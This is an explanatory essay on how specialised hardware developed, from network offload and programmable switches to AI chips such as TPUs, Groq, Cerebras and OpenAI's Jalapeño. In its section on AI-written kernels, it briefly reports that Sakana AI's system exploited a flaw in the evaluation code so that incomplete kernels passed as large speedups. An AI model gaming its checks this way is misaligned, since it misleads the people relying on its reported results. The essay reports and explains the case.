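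TCP, the protocol that numbers packets and resends lost ones, runs on the computers at each end of a connection. Makers of network cards repeatedly tried to move it from the computer's main processor (CPU) to the card, an approach known as TCP offload. In *TCP offload is a dumb idea whose time has come*, Mogul (2003) explained that these attempts had mostly failed because of basic performance problems, practical difficulties in deployment and a poor choice of applications. CPUs were also still improving quickly in 2003, so a card's processor could soon be slower than the CPU.

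The end-to-end argument is compatible with TCP offload, since the network card is part of the computer at the end of the connection. But if data is corrupted on its way to main memory after the card has checked it, only a further check by the application will find the error.

Mogul thought TCP offload would make sense for one purpose, supporting remote direct memory access in storage systems, which were about to move from special cables to ordinary Ethernet. In remote direct memory access, the network card places incoming data directly into the right part of memory, which it can do only if it also handles TCP. The benefit comes from not having the CPU copy the data, which took more processing time than TCP's own calculations.

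### Microsoft's FPGA cards

Cloud computing gave companies a stronger reason to move work onto the network card. A cloud provider runs several customers' virtual machines on each server. For every packet, it has to translate private addresses, apply firewall rules, balance load and measure usage. Microsoft at first did this on the server's CPU, in software it could update at any time.

As network speeds rose from 1 to 40 gigabits a second, Microsoft's networking software used more and more of the processor cores that the company wanted to rent out. *Azure Accelerated Networking* (Firestone, Putnam and colleagues, 2018) puts the maximum revenue from one core at about $900 a year. At that rate, one core on each of a million servers would be worth up to $900 million a year.

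A standard feature called SR-IOV lets a virtual machine use the network card directly. This is fast, but the packets bypass Microsoft's rules. Microsoft solved the problem much as OpenFlow had. Software on the CPU processes the first packet of each connection, works out the combined effect of all the rules, and writes it as one entry in a table on the card. The card applies that entry to all later packets. Even short connections usually have at least 7 to 10 packets, and the card handles all but the first, or roughly 86 to 90 percent.

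Firestone and colleagues considered several kinds of hardware for the card.

- ASICs were potentially the fastest, but took one to two years from specification to finished chip, and servers stay in use for about five years. Microsoft would have had to predict its needs up to seven years ahead, although its rules changed within weeks or months. If the chip lacked a single necessary feature, the affected traffic had to go back to software and lost nearly all the benefit.
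- Chips with many small CPU cores were easy to program and worked well at 10 gigabits a second. At 40 they needed nearly four times as many cores, often added delays of 10 microseconds or more, and could not speed up a single connection much, because one core usually had to handle all of it.
- FPGAs could process packets in a long pipeline, like an ASIC, and Microsoft could rewire them in servers already in use. The company also had experience with them, since it already used thousands to rank search results for Bing.

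Microsoft chose FPGAs and put them in every new Azure server from late 2015. By 2018 more than a million servers had them. Virtual machines could exchange data at 32 gigabits a second with delays consistently below 15 microseconds. These are Microsoft's own figures, but they describe a service in daily use rather than a laboratory test.

Microsoft chose FPGAs, though they were less efficient than ASICs, because it expected the cards' function to change while they were in service. Design cost cannot explain the choice, because Microsoft could have spread the cost of designing an ASIC over a million cards. Each card would probably also have been cheaper to make with an ASIC than with an FPGA.

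### Data processing units

Cards that combine processor cores with packet circuits are now called data processing units, or DPUs, though Intel calls its own infrastructure processing units. Intel developed its first, Mount Evans, with Google. It handles 200 gigabits a second and has a forwarding pipeline that customers can program in P4. When Intel ended Tofino, its programmable switch, McKeown wrote that P4 would remain central to these cards, so programmable forwarding continued at the edge of the network.

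The cards save CPU time, but McKeown told Morgan that cloud companies mainly wanted a safe place to run their own software, separate from their customers' software. Saltzer, Reed and Clark's rule puts functions at the ends of the network. A cloud provider cannot leave its firewall rules to a customer who may want to break them, so the card gives the provider its own computer at the customer's end.

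### Switches that add up numbers

Switches can help chips combine their results when many of them train an AI model together. Each chip works on different examples and calculates its own adjustments to the weights, called gradients. The chips then have to add their gradients together, and each needs a copy of the total.

When the network only forwards data, chips often sum gradients by passing partial sums around a ring. With n chips that each hold D bytes of gradients, each chip sends 2D(n − 1)/n bytes, which is 1.75D for eight chips and close to 2D for many. If the switch adds the gradients, each chip sends its D bytes once and receives the total once, which cuts the traffic from each chip by up to half.

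*Affordable HPC* describes two systems, SwitchML and ATP, that add gradients on programmable switches. ATP can do this across several racks. The paper also notes that the switches have little memory, cannot run the more complicated step that turns gradients into new weights, and are expensive for small data centres. Tofino could not add floating-point numbers, so SwitchML's servers convert gradients to integers before sending them.

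*Canary* (2023) used Tofino for the same task and tried to avoid congested paths. A Tofino pipeline can process 1.2 billion packets a second, but it can perform only simple operations on each. *Canary* therefore had one of the servers complete each sum and kept the switch's program as small as possible. This fits the end-to-end argument well, because the switch speeds up a calculation that the servers can still finish.

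Nvidia builds circuits for addition into its InfiniBand and NVLink switches, under the name SHARP. Addition is a stable function that nearly all large training jobs need, so it suits a fixed circuit better than most experimental network features. Users can choose among the operations Nvidia provides but cannot write new ones.

More complex AI tasks still need other hardware alongside the switch. *FENIX* (2025) analyses passing traffic with neural networks, dividing the work between a programmable switch and FPGAs. Broadcom has gone further towards fixed hardware by building neural traffic analysis into its Trident 5 switch chip. According to *FENIX*, open ways to program such features are still rare.

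### Who gained control

In 2008, anyone building a network had to use the same equipment as everyone else, with the features already built in, as McKeown recalled in Shein (2018), *The First 10 Years of Software Defined Networking*. He told Morgan that one reason networking had become more closed than computing was that a switch maker only had to show that its product followed the standards, and could keep everything inside secret. A CPU maker, by contrast, must publish its instruction set, or nobody can write programs for the chip.

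Separating the control plane moved many decisions from equipment makers to network operators. An operator with its own controller could choose paths by its own rules and use switches from different makers. By 2012, Google had converted its entire private long-distance network to this approach, using switch chips that any company could buy. McKeown says the large cloud companies now all run slightly non-standard networks and treat the differences as a competitive advantage.

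The fast path in network hardware mostly stayed in fixed circuits. Network operators could get much of what they wanted by changing table entries, and the few who needed more could often do the extra work on network cards. Graphics developers, by contrast, needed to change the calculation performed on each vertex and pixel, so it had to become programmable, and millions of gamers paid for the new chips.

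The owner of a programmable chip does not always have full control over it. *FENIX* notes that commercial switches often hide their functions behind the maker's own operating system, and Tofino's compiler was closed-source for as long as customers could order the chip. The companies that gained most could write their own network software and, in Microsoft's case, design their own circuits. Their customers can set up private networks and firewall rules, but only within the options the provider allows, and the provider can reprogram the network cards without replacing them.

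## How chips steer AI research, and the cost of programming new ones

Graphics and network engineers often changed their hardware because software needed something new. Hardware also influences AI research, because researchers tend to pursue ideas that run well on the chips they already have. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

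Hooker's main example is the neural network. By her account, researchers first described backpropagation, the method for working out how each weight should change, in 1963, and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks for images followed in the 1980s, yet most of the field accepted deep networks only about three decades later. CPUs were poor at large matrix products, and many of the specialised AI machines built in the 1980s were designed for LISP and Prolog, languages suited to logical rules. Without a consumer market, nobody could afford to keep improving such machines.

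GPUs did have a consumer market. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker writes that a 2013 paper did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The 2013 team actually used three machines with four GPUs each, which is still far less hardware than the Google researchers used.

This history makes it hard to doubt that deep networks needed parallel hardware. It is much less clear how many years hardware delayed them, since large collections of labelled images and better training methods arrived at about the same time. Hooker accepts that a breakthrough needs several conditions at once and that the lack of any one can prevent it. The history also supports making chips programmable, since researchers could use a chip designed for games only because its makers had made it programmable.

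### Capsule networks

Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017. An artificial neuron produces one number. A capsule produces several, which together indicate whether an object or part is in the picture, along with its position, size and angle. Capsules for parts, such as an eye or a nose, each predict what the whole should look like. Where these predictions agree, the network strengthens the connections from those capsules to the capsule for the whole, over a few rounds. Researchers hoped this would make the network better than a convolutional network at recognising objects from new angles.

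*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes an attempt to run capsules on accelerators. The calculations ran reasonably well on CPUs, but good speed on GPUs and TPUs depended on a small set of kernels that engineers had tuned by hand for common operations, and capsules did not match any of them. Compilers that generate new kernels automatically were not much help. After an hour's search, one kernel generated for an ordinary convolution was still eight times slower than it should have been. The easiest and fastest option was to build the capsule calculation out of existing operations, but this meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

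Most of these obstacles were in software. Barham and Isard also report that one compiler took about 17 minutes to find a capsule kernel that beat a hand-tuned one. The GPU could therefore run the calculation faster than its standard software allowed. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) treated the operation as many small matrix products and developed two ways to speed it up.

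Another, simpler explanation for the failure of capsules is that the design doesn't work. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained 121 versions and did not find the hierarchy of parts and wholes that is supposed to form inside them. In one network with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training. In the middle layers, a capsule sent its output to fewer than two others on average, whatever the picture showed. They attribute the loss of capsules to vanishing gradients, which are training signals too weak to change the weights. The best capsule design they cite classified 60 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, compared with about 90 percent for the best convolutional networks and transformers.

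These faults appeared in networks small enough to train on existing chips, so slow kernels can't be the whole explanation. A defender of Hooker could reply that convolutional networks had faults too, and that thousands of cheap experiments helped researchers fix them. Similar experiments might have fixed these faults, but nobody can check. Hooker concedes it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and the ideas most affected may be ones no one tried.

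People can also easily misjudge which ideas the hardware disfavours. In text diffusion, a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect this method, but working on many tokens together suits a GPU better than ordinary text generation does, because the chip reads the weights less often.

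### Models designed around chips

Developers' accounts of their own design choices are better evidence, because they sometimes describe the options they rejected. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually detailed accounts. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how this hardware affected the model.

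DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. The experts are spread over several servers, and links inside a server were about four times as fast as links between servers. If a token's eight chosen experts were on eight servers, it had to cross the slower links eight times. DeepSeek therefore put 32 experts on each server and allowed a token to use experts on at most four servers. The token crossed the slower links once for each server, and the faster links carried it to the right GPUs. This halved the worst-case traffic between servers, but the model could no longer always use the eight experts that suited a token best.

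For its next model, the company removed the limit on servers and redesigned how it divided the work among chips to keep training efficient, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A new kernel also processes experts in small groups, so that chips can calculate with one group while data for the next is still arriving. The larger V4 model performs 6,144 arithmetic operations for each byte sent between chips, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second needs a connection of only about 163 gigabytes a second for communication to add no time. The apparent hardware limit on the model's design depended partly on software.

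Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek also tested LogFMT, a number format that their chips could not use efficiently. It takes the logarithms of a block of 128 numbers and spreads the available codes evenly between the smallest and the largest. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, the 8-bit version gave better training accuracy than the two standard 8-bit formats, and a 10-bit version did about as well as 16-bit numbers. But DeepSeek did not use the format, because the GPUs were slow at logarithms and exponentials, and converting the numbers during communication could have added 50 to 100 percent overhead.

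This is a clearer case of a hardware lottery than capsule networks, since the developers had evidence that the method worked and rejected it because of the chip. It is also a much smaller case, because DeepSeek lost some efficiency in one part of the system rather than a new approach to AI.

Hardware similarly influenced a larger design, Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that Gu and Dao published in 2023. Its central calculation ran mostly on a GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. They restricted the mathematics slightly for Mamba-2 the following year so that the GPU's matrix units could do most of the calculation, which made the central layer two to eight times faster.

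Some methods succeed even though they fit the hardware badly. DeepSeek's V4 uses sparse attention, in which the model selects a limited number of stored entries for each new token instead of reading all of them. This needs custom kernels, because chips handle long, regular blocks of data better than scattered pieces. For a text of a million tokens, sparse attention and compression of the stored entries together reduced the arithmetic per token to 27 percent of the previous model's and the stored data to 10 percent. DeepSeek also adopted Muon, a training method that needs whole matrices of gradients, although the usual way of saving memory splits them among chips. Its engineers worked out a new way to divide the data that typically used less than 10 percent extra memory.

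V4 stores the weights of its experts as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory now and is also a bet on future chips. Existing chips multiply these weights by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, but DeepSeek calculates that future hardware could be a third more efficient. Chip makers, in turn, look at the models already in use. Hooker cites an estimate that a chip is worth developing only if its use lasts more than three years, which favours established methods. Chen and colleagues describe the result as algorithms "designed around yesterday's systems" and chips optimised for today's work.

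### Moving programs between chips

It is possible to measure what researchers lose by leaving their usual tools, even though nobody can count the ideas they never tried. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested whether functions from three common AI frameworks, the software in which researchers write their models, worked on both GPUs and TPUs. The frameworks were PyTorch, from Meta, and TensorFlow and JAX, from Google.

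The researchers ranked each framework's functions by how often they were used in millions of public Python files, then took the 20 most used and five random ones from each tenth of the list. After exclusions, 63 to 65 functions per framework remained. They ran the framework's own tests for these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU, and counted a function as a partial failure if it passed only some of its tests.

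| Framework | GPU: partial failure | GPU: complete failure | TPU: partial failure | TPU: complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 8% | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| PyTorch | 3% | 5% | 27% | 17% |
| JAX | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

Of PyTorch's 20 most-used functions, 46 percent failed at least partly on the TPU, about the same share as in the whole sample. The most common reason for failure was that nobody had written a kernel for that operation on that chip.

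Many functions that did work were much slower on the TPU. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both chips, 35 took more than ten times as long on the TPU. Sorting a list of numbers by position went from 0.16 milliseconds to 948 milliseconds, about 6,000 times as long. But with JAX, 56 of 61 functions were faster on the TPU.

Mince and colleagues conclude that specialised hardware impedes innovation, but their JAX results suggest that the main obstacle is software. The same TPU ran 97 percent of the JAX functions without any failure. Google had designed JAX around XLA, its compiler for TPUs, whereas PyTorch added support for XLA later. The timings also exaggerate the slowdown for real work. The tests were short, so fixed overheads such as copying data and recompiling a function for each new input size took up much of the time. PyTorch's standard convolution,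 which makes heavy use of the TPU's matrix unit, was only 1.5 times slower.

The study describes PyTorch 1.12, from 2022, on chips introduced in 2018. PyTorch 2.0 followed in March 2023 with a compiler that generates many kernels automatically, and Google has since worked with Meta on better PyTorch support for TPUs, so the failure rates are out of date. The difference between frameworks on the same chip is a more lasting result. It shows how much a chip's usefulness to researchers depends on software written after the chip is made.

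### CUDA and its rivals

PyTorch alone had 2,898 functions and classes when Mince and colleagues counted them. Many are combinations of others, but the maker of a new chip still has to supply kernels for hundreds of basic operations, often in several number formats, and tune them for different matrix sizes. Nvidia has been doing this since it released CUDA in 2007. CUDA now includes a programming language, a compiler, debugging tools and libraries of tuned kernels, such as cuBLAS for matrix products. Researchers publish code for CUDA because their colleagues have Nvidia GPUs, and the published code is one reason those colleagues buy them.

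Competitors have tried several ways around this. AMD's HIP language copies CUDA closely enough for tools to translate much of the existing CUDA code. Google's XLA compiles a whole model into code for the chip, so most users never write a kernel. OpenAI's Triton and the newer TileLang let programmers describe a kernel as operations on blocks of data and leave the details of each chip to a compiler.

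A portable language doesn't guarantee speed. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. One training step ran 206,503 kernels in about 40 seconds, many of them for less than 20 millionths of a second. In the units that handle operations other than matrix products, moving data took about 7.4 times as long as calculating. Some of the kernels already worked in Triton, but the engineers rewrote them in AscendC, Huawei's own language, so they could control which data stayed in the chip's small internal memory.

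Much of the gain from such work comes from fusion, which combines several kernels into one. Suppose a model multiplies every number in a long list by a constant, adds a second constant and sets negative results to zero. Three separate kernels would each read the list from main memory and write it back. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps and writes the result, which cuts memory traffic by two thirds.

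V4's design would have needed hundreds of small operations, and DeepSeek used TileLang to combine most of them into fused kernels. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), most layers need only 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to write an answer. This makes popular models much easier to move to a new chip than research code. A company serving one model can tune a few dozen kernels by hand, while a researcher may need any function in the framework, including rarely used ones.

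DeepSeek's work also shows that a skilled customer can do without parts of Nvidia's software. The company replaced Nvidia's cuBLAS library with its own because cuBLAS could not guarantee that a token would get exactly the same result at any position in a batch. It tested its kernel for groups of experts on Nvidia and Huawei chips, and found it 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong unfused versions in general inference. But it published only the CUDA version, so outside developers with Nvidia chips benefited first.

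### Kernels written by AI

Kernel writing suits AI systems well, because a computer can run each attempt, compare its output with a known answer and time it. In February 2025, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues at Stanford released KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks ranging from single operations to complete networks. In each task, a language model has to write a faster replacement for a piece of PyTorch code. The evaluation program runs the new kernel on random inputs and accepts it if the output is close enough to PyTorch's.

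Given one attempt per task on an Nvidia L40S GPU, the best models wrote a correct kernel that matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20 percent of cases. On tasks that combined several operations, the success rate of DeepSeek's R1 model rose from 36 percent to 72 percent when it could see error messages and timing data and try again.

Checking the results proved harder than expected. Also in February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said had made some kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found that one of the fastest kernels did not do the full calculation. The system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let incomplete kernels pass, and Sakana revised its claims. A kernel can also be correct for the sizes in a test and wrong for others. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers, reports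 that evaluators have responded by testing many configurations and adding tools that detect memory errors. It also notes that models now produce candidate kernels faster than anyone can compile, check and time them.

TileLang allows stricter checks. DeepSeek configures it so that a kernel can reproduce the output of a hand-written CUDA version bit for bit. TileLang also uses Z3, an automated theorem prover, to verify properties of the formulas that determine where a kernel reads and writes. These proofs cover every input size, not just a sample, but they don't show that the whole kernel computes the right function.

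Google DeepMind avoided most of the problem by giving its AlphaEvolve system a narrower task. In 2025 the system searched for better ways to divide large matrix products into blocks for Google's TPUs, without changing the calculation. The kernels ran 23 percent faster on average, which cut the training time of Gemini models by 1 percent.

Meta's KernelEvolve, published in December 2025, is more relevant to new chips. It writes kernels for Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. Language models' training data contained little or no public code for MTIA, so Meta gave the system a library of documents about the chip. The system writes many candidates, tests and profiles them, and refines the best. It produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks and for 160 basic PyTorch operations on all three kinds of chip. According to Meta, work that took experts weeks now takes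 hours, and kernels for its own products ran up to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions.

The 17-fold figure is for one operation, and ordinary PyTorch code is much easier to improve on than a kernel that experts have already tuned. AlphaEvolve's 23 percent is probably a better guide to how much improvement remains in heavily used kernels. The coverage on MTIA matters more, because a missing kernel was the most common cause of failure in the tests by Mince and colleagues.

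### Two opposite effects

Cheaper kernels lower the cost of adopting an unusual chip, but they can also make the GPU it would replace more efficient. The simple break-even rule, in which savings over the life of a function must exceed the one-off cost, shows how these effects interact. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $80 million a year on GPUs and could do the same work for $40 million a year on its own chip, which would cost $50 million to design and $30 million to write software for.

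| Situation | One-off cost | Yearly saving | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers write all the kernels | $80 million | $40 million | 24 months |
| AI cuts the software cost to $5 million | $55 million | $40 million | about 17 months |
| AI also makes the GPUs' work a quarter cheaper | $55 million | $20 million | 33 months |
| AI makes work on both chips a quarter cheaper | $55 million | $30 million | 22 months |

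The outcome depends on which chip gains more from tuning. A new chip usually has more room for improvement, since many of its kernels are missing or slow, while engineers have worked on the main GPU kernels for years. But language models have far more public GPU code to learn from. Meta could make up for this with its internal documents, but an outside developer may not have access to the chip maker's documents. AI-written kernels probably help new accelerators more than GPUs, at least when the company writing the kernels owns the chip or has the maker's cooperation. OpenAI's use of AI in designing the Jalapeño chip suggests that AI may also lower the other part of the one-off cost.

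This would do more to weaken CUDA's hold on customers than to spread control widely. The companies best placed to benefit already have their own chips, strong models and enough work to justify the testing.

For researchers with an ordinary GPU, the main benefit is that an AI system can now write a kernel for an unfamiliar operation in an afternoon. Barham and Isard complained that such operations ran badly until an expert wrote a kernel for them. A new capsule network would therefore face a much lower barrier than the original did. A new kernel wouldn't solve LogFMT's problem, because the chip lacks fast circuits for logarithms and software can't add them.

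## AI chips in service

Better kernels help a chip use the circuits it has, but they can't make its memory faster, and memory usually sets the pace when a chip generates text. A model with 8 billion weights of one byte each occupies 8 gigabytes. To write one token for a single user, the chip has to read all of them. Nvidia's H200 GPU reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so its limit is

4,800 gigabytes per second / 8 gigabytes per token = 600 tokens per second

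Faster memory would raise this limit, and so would smaller weights: with 4-bit weights it doubles to 1,200.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

The chip's arithmetic units, rather than its memory, limit how fast it reads a prompt. A 4,000-token prompt needs about 2 × 8 billion × 4,000 = 64 trillion operations, which take 32 milliseconds at the H200's peak of roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Reading the weights takes only 1.7 milliseconds, because the chip reads them once for the whole prompt. Engineers call this phase "prefill" and the token-by-token writing after it "decode".

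Batching, or serving many users from one reading of the weights, makes decode more efficient, but the chip still has to read a separate key-value cache for each user. This cache holds a key and a value for each earlier token of the user's text. Patel and Singh give its size as

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last 2 is the number of bytes per number. For Llama 3 8B, the cache takes 0.54 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes at about 128,000. The next table is for an H200 at the shorter length, with memory speed as the only limit.

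| Users served together | Gigabytes read per step | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 562 | 562 |
| 8 | 12.3 | 390 | 3,120 |
| 32 | 25.2 | 191 | 6,100 |
| 128 | 76.7 | 63 | 8,000 |

Serving 32 users instead of one raises total output elevenfold but cuts each user's speed to a third. Beyond 32 users, the chip spends most of its time reading caches, and total output cannot exceed about 8,900 tokens a second. A single user with a 128,000-token text gets 190 tokens a second, because the cache is twice the size of the weights.

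An operator therefore has to choose between total output and the speed each user gets. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) point out in *Cerebras*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that some customers pay heavily for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that promised 2.5 times the speed.

Software can also get more tokens from each read of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. If the draft model predicts seven tokens, one check yields eight tokens when every prediction is right and fewer otherwise.

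### What each design fixes

All the main AI chips multiply matrices in dedicated circuits. They differ more in where they store weights and how they move data.

| Design | Fixed in the hardware | Left to software |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | Matrix block sizes, number formats, sparsity pattern | Models, kernels and most decisions about data |
| Google TPU | Large matrix grids; in the eighth generation, a balance suited to training or to inference | Models, order of operations, movement of data |
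| Amazon Trainium | Large matrix grids | Models, kernels, custom operations |
| Groq LPU | A small, very fast memory and predictable timing | The moment at which every operation happens |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | The ratio of memory to arithmetic, and a narrow link to other chips | Programs for each core, division of a model among wafers |
| Etched | Matrix grids chosen for transformers | Weights and model variants |
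| OpenAI Jalapeño | A slice of memory beside each group of circuits, and a network for common exchanges | Models, kernels, placement of data |

Nvidia has kept one programming system while adding fixed-function units to its GPUs. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists the additions, from the first matrix units in 2017 to dedicated memory for those units in the Blackwell generation. Xie and colleagues report that Nvidia has also cut the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific programs need, to "basically nothing". Those programs still run on the newest GPUs, but a programmable chip can become a poor choice for work it used to do well.

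### Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium

The first TPU ran inference only. According to figures Peake repeats, it had 29 times a CPU's throughput on neural networks and 80 times its energy efficiency. In its 2017 paper on the chip, Google also compared it with a GPU of the time and reported that the TPU was roughly 15 to 30 times faster overall than both. That GPU had no matrix units, so the result doesn't apply to later GPUs. Memory was already the main constraint in 2017. Google estimated that the GPU's faster memory would have tripled the TPU's speed.

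Google's second TPU could train models as well as run them, and for several generations the company used its main chips for both jobs. In 2026 it separated the jobs again, introducing the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*).

Training keeps thousands of chips busy with large, regular exchanges, so the 8t still uses the older network, in which each chip connects to its neighbours in three dimensions. An answer to a user has to wait for many small exchanges, so the 8i has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory and a new network with shorter routes, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026). It also has a dedicated circuit for combining results from different parts of the chip. Google says this circuit makes the delay up to five times shorter, according to The Energy Mag's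 *Google Announces New Eighth-Gen TPUs, Splitting Architecture to Power "Agentic Era"*.

Google can justify separate chip designs for training and inference because it has enough of each kind of work to keep both busy. It can also plan the number of each chip months ahead, since a job doesn't switch between training and inference while it is running.

Amazon first sold separate chips, Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training, but now uses Trainium for both. Trainium's matrix grid resembles the TPU's, and small programmable processors beside the grid can run operations that Amazon did not foresee. Trainium3 began shipping in December 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Peake, so Trainium is one of the few designs besides Nvidia's and Google's that a leading developer uses heavily.

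### Groq and Cerebras

Groq and Cerebras addressed the memory limit by keeping weights in SRAM, the fast memory that sits among a chip's arithmetic circuits. This makes their chips faster, but they hold less data because SRAM takes far more space per bit than the stacked memory beside a GPU.

Groq also removed most of the circuits that manage timing. On a GPU, hardware selects which work to run as the program runs, while other work waits for data. Groq's compiler schedules everything before the program starts, including the clock cycle in which each instruction will run and each number will arrive, so nothing has to queue. This method suits a transformer's regular layers, but it works less well for a mixture of experts, where the next weights depend on the token and can't be known in advance.

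Memory capacity is the larger problem. Groq's third-generation chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights occupies 500 gigabytes and would need 1,000 of these chips to store its weights alone.

In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of programmable chips, licensed Groq's technology and hired much of its team in a deal worth about $20 billion. It now plans to pair its GPUs, which have room for the large caches, with Groq's more specialised chips, which would handle the one part of the work where the GPUs were slow.

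Cerebras's WSE-3 is a whole silicon wafer that has not been cut into separate chips. Its 84 identical areas are wired together, and its 44 gigabytes of SRAM can deliver 21,000 terabytes a second. Dividing that by the small model's 8 gigabytes gives 2.6 million tokens a second, so the limit comes from delays elsewhere. In practice, Cerebras serves models at thousands of tokens a second, still far faster than any GPU.

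A chip the size of a wafer always has defects, so Cerebras builds 970,000 small cores on each wafer, uses 900,000 of them, and has special masks made for each batch to route around the faulty cores. Xie and colleagues estimate that the wafer costs about $20,000 and the complete system about $450,000, mostly because of masks, power delivery, cooling and memory.

Cerebras's cores are programmable, but software can't raise the wafer's limited external bandwidth. All 84 areas of the wafer must be identical for the wiring to line up, so Cerebras can't add circuits for external links to the outer ones alone. One wafer can exchange 150 gigabytes a second with other hardware, a sixth of what a single Blackwell GPU can. Developers therefore have to place whole layers of a model on each wafer and pass only small intermediate results between wafers. Llama 3 70B takes four wafers. To keep them all busy,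 the operator must have about four batches in progress, and the batches' caches compete with the weights for space.

Long texts put more pressure on the limited fast memory of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips. In a sample of about 432,000 requests from coding tools, Xie and colleagues found a median length of 96,000 tokens, and almost half the requests exceeded the 128,000 tokens that Cerebras's public service accepts. They calculate that the 24 Cerebras systems in their example of running DeepSeek's V4 cost as much as five racks of Nvidia's GB300. The five racks have about 100 terabytes of fast memory, compared with about one terabyte on the 24 Cerebras wafers.

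Newer manufacturing processes won't add much on-chip memory, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras's latest wafer has only 10 percent more SRAM than the one before. OpenAI has nevertheless committed to 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity by 2028, because it has customers who will pay for speed.

### What became of Etched

Etched originally planned a chip that would run only transformer models. In 2024, before any customer had the chip, the company projected that a server with eight of them would generate more than 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 70B. By August 2026, Etched had widened its plan to include other models, investors valued it at $21 billion, and it had its first customer, the trading firm Jane Street.

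Etched has survived, but its history doesn't test its original bet. That would take years of service during which transformers either kept their place or lost it. The size of the chip's matrix grids is also fixed, and this may matter sooner, because even a transformer can run badly if its dimensions don't suit the grid. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) note in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that Etched's grids are very large, as are those of TPUs and Trainium. If a grid is 256 columns wide and a model's matrix is 300 wide, the matrix needs two passes that could have covered 512 columns, so 41 percent of the capacity is wasted. With a 64-wide grid, it needs five passes that could have covered 320 columns, and 6 percent is wasted.

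### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom on 24 June. OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking, and Celestica is building the boards and racks. The chip is for inference only, but OpenAI intends it to run any large language model.

The company presented Jalapeño's architecture at the Hot Chips conference in August. On a GPU, any core can read any part of the memory through shared caches and wiring. This is convenient for programmers, but memory requests take long routes and delay one another. Jalapeño has 64 groups of circuits, called core slices, each with its own slice of the memory next to it.

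1. Before the model starts, software puts a share of the weights into each memory slice.
2. Each core slice reads its own share and multiplies it by the matching part of the input.
3. A separate network, which handles only common exchanges of this kind, combines the partial results.
4. A slower general network carries any other traffic.

Jalapeño's matrix units are systolic arrays like the TPU's, but they can handle smaller blocks. Vector and scalar units handle the other operations. Like those of a CPU, the cores have caches and can run instructions out of order. Most AI accelerators instead rely on software to order instructions and explicitly move data into on-chip memory. Jalapeño depends on fetching data shortly before a core needs it, and good timings are hard to find by hand. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, OpenAI uses its coding system, Codex, to search for them.

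One package has 216 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 15.4 terabytes a second. It performs up to 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations a second and is rated at 700 watts. A rack links 128 packages, and 16 racks can work as one system.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell generation on three public models. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. Throughput includes both prompt and answer tokens and is divided by the chips' rated power.

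| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens a second per kilowatt, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Shortest time for a request, seconds | Fastest writing, tokens a second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.03 and 1.80 | 1,459 and 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.65 and 5.99 | 700 and 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.56 and 5.31 | 694 and 182 |

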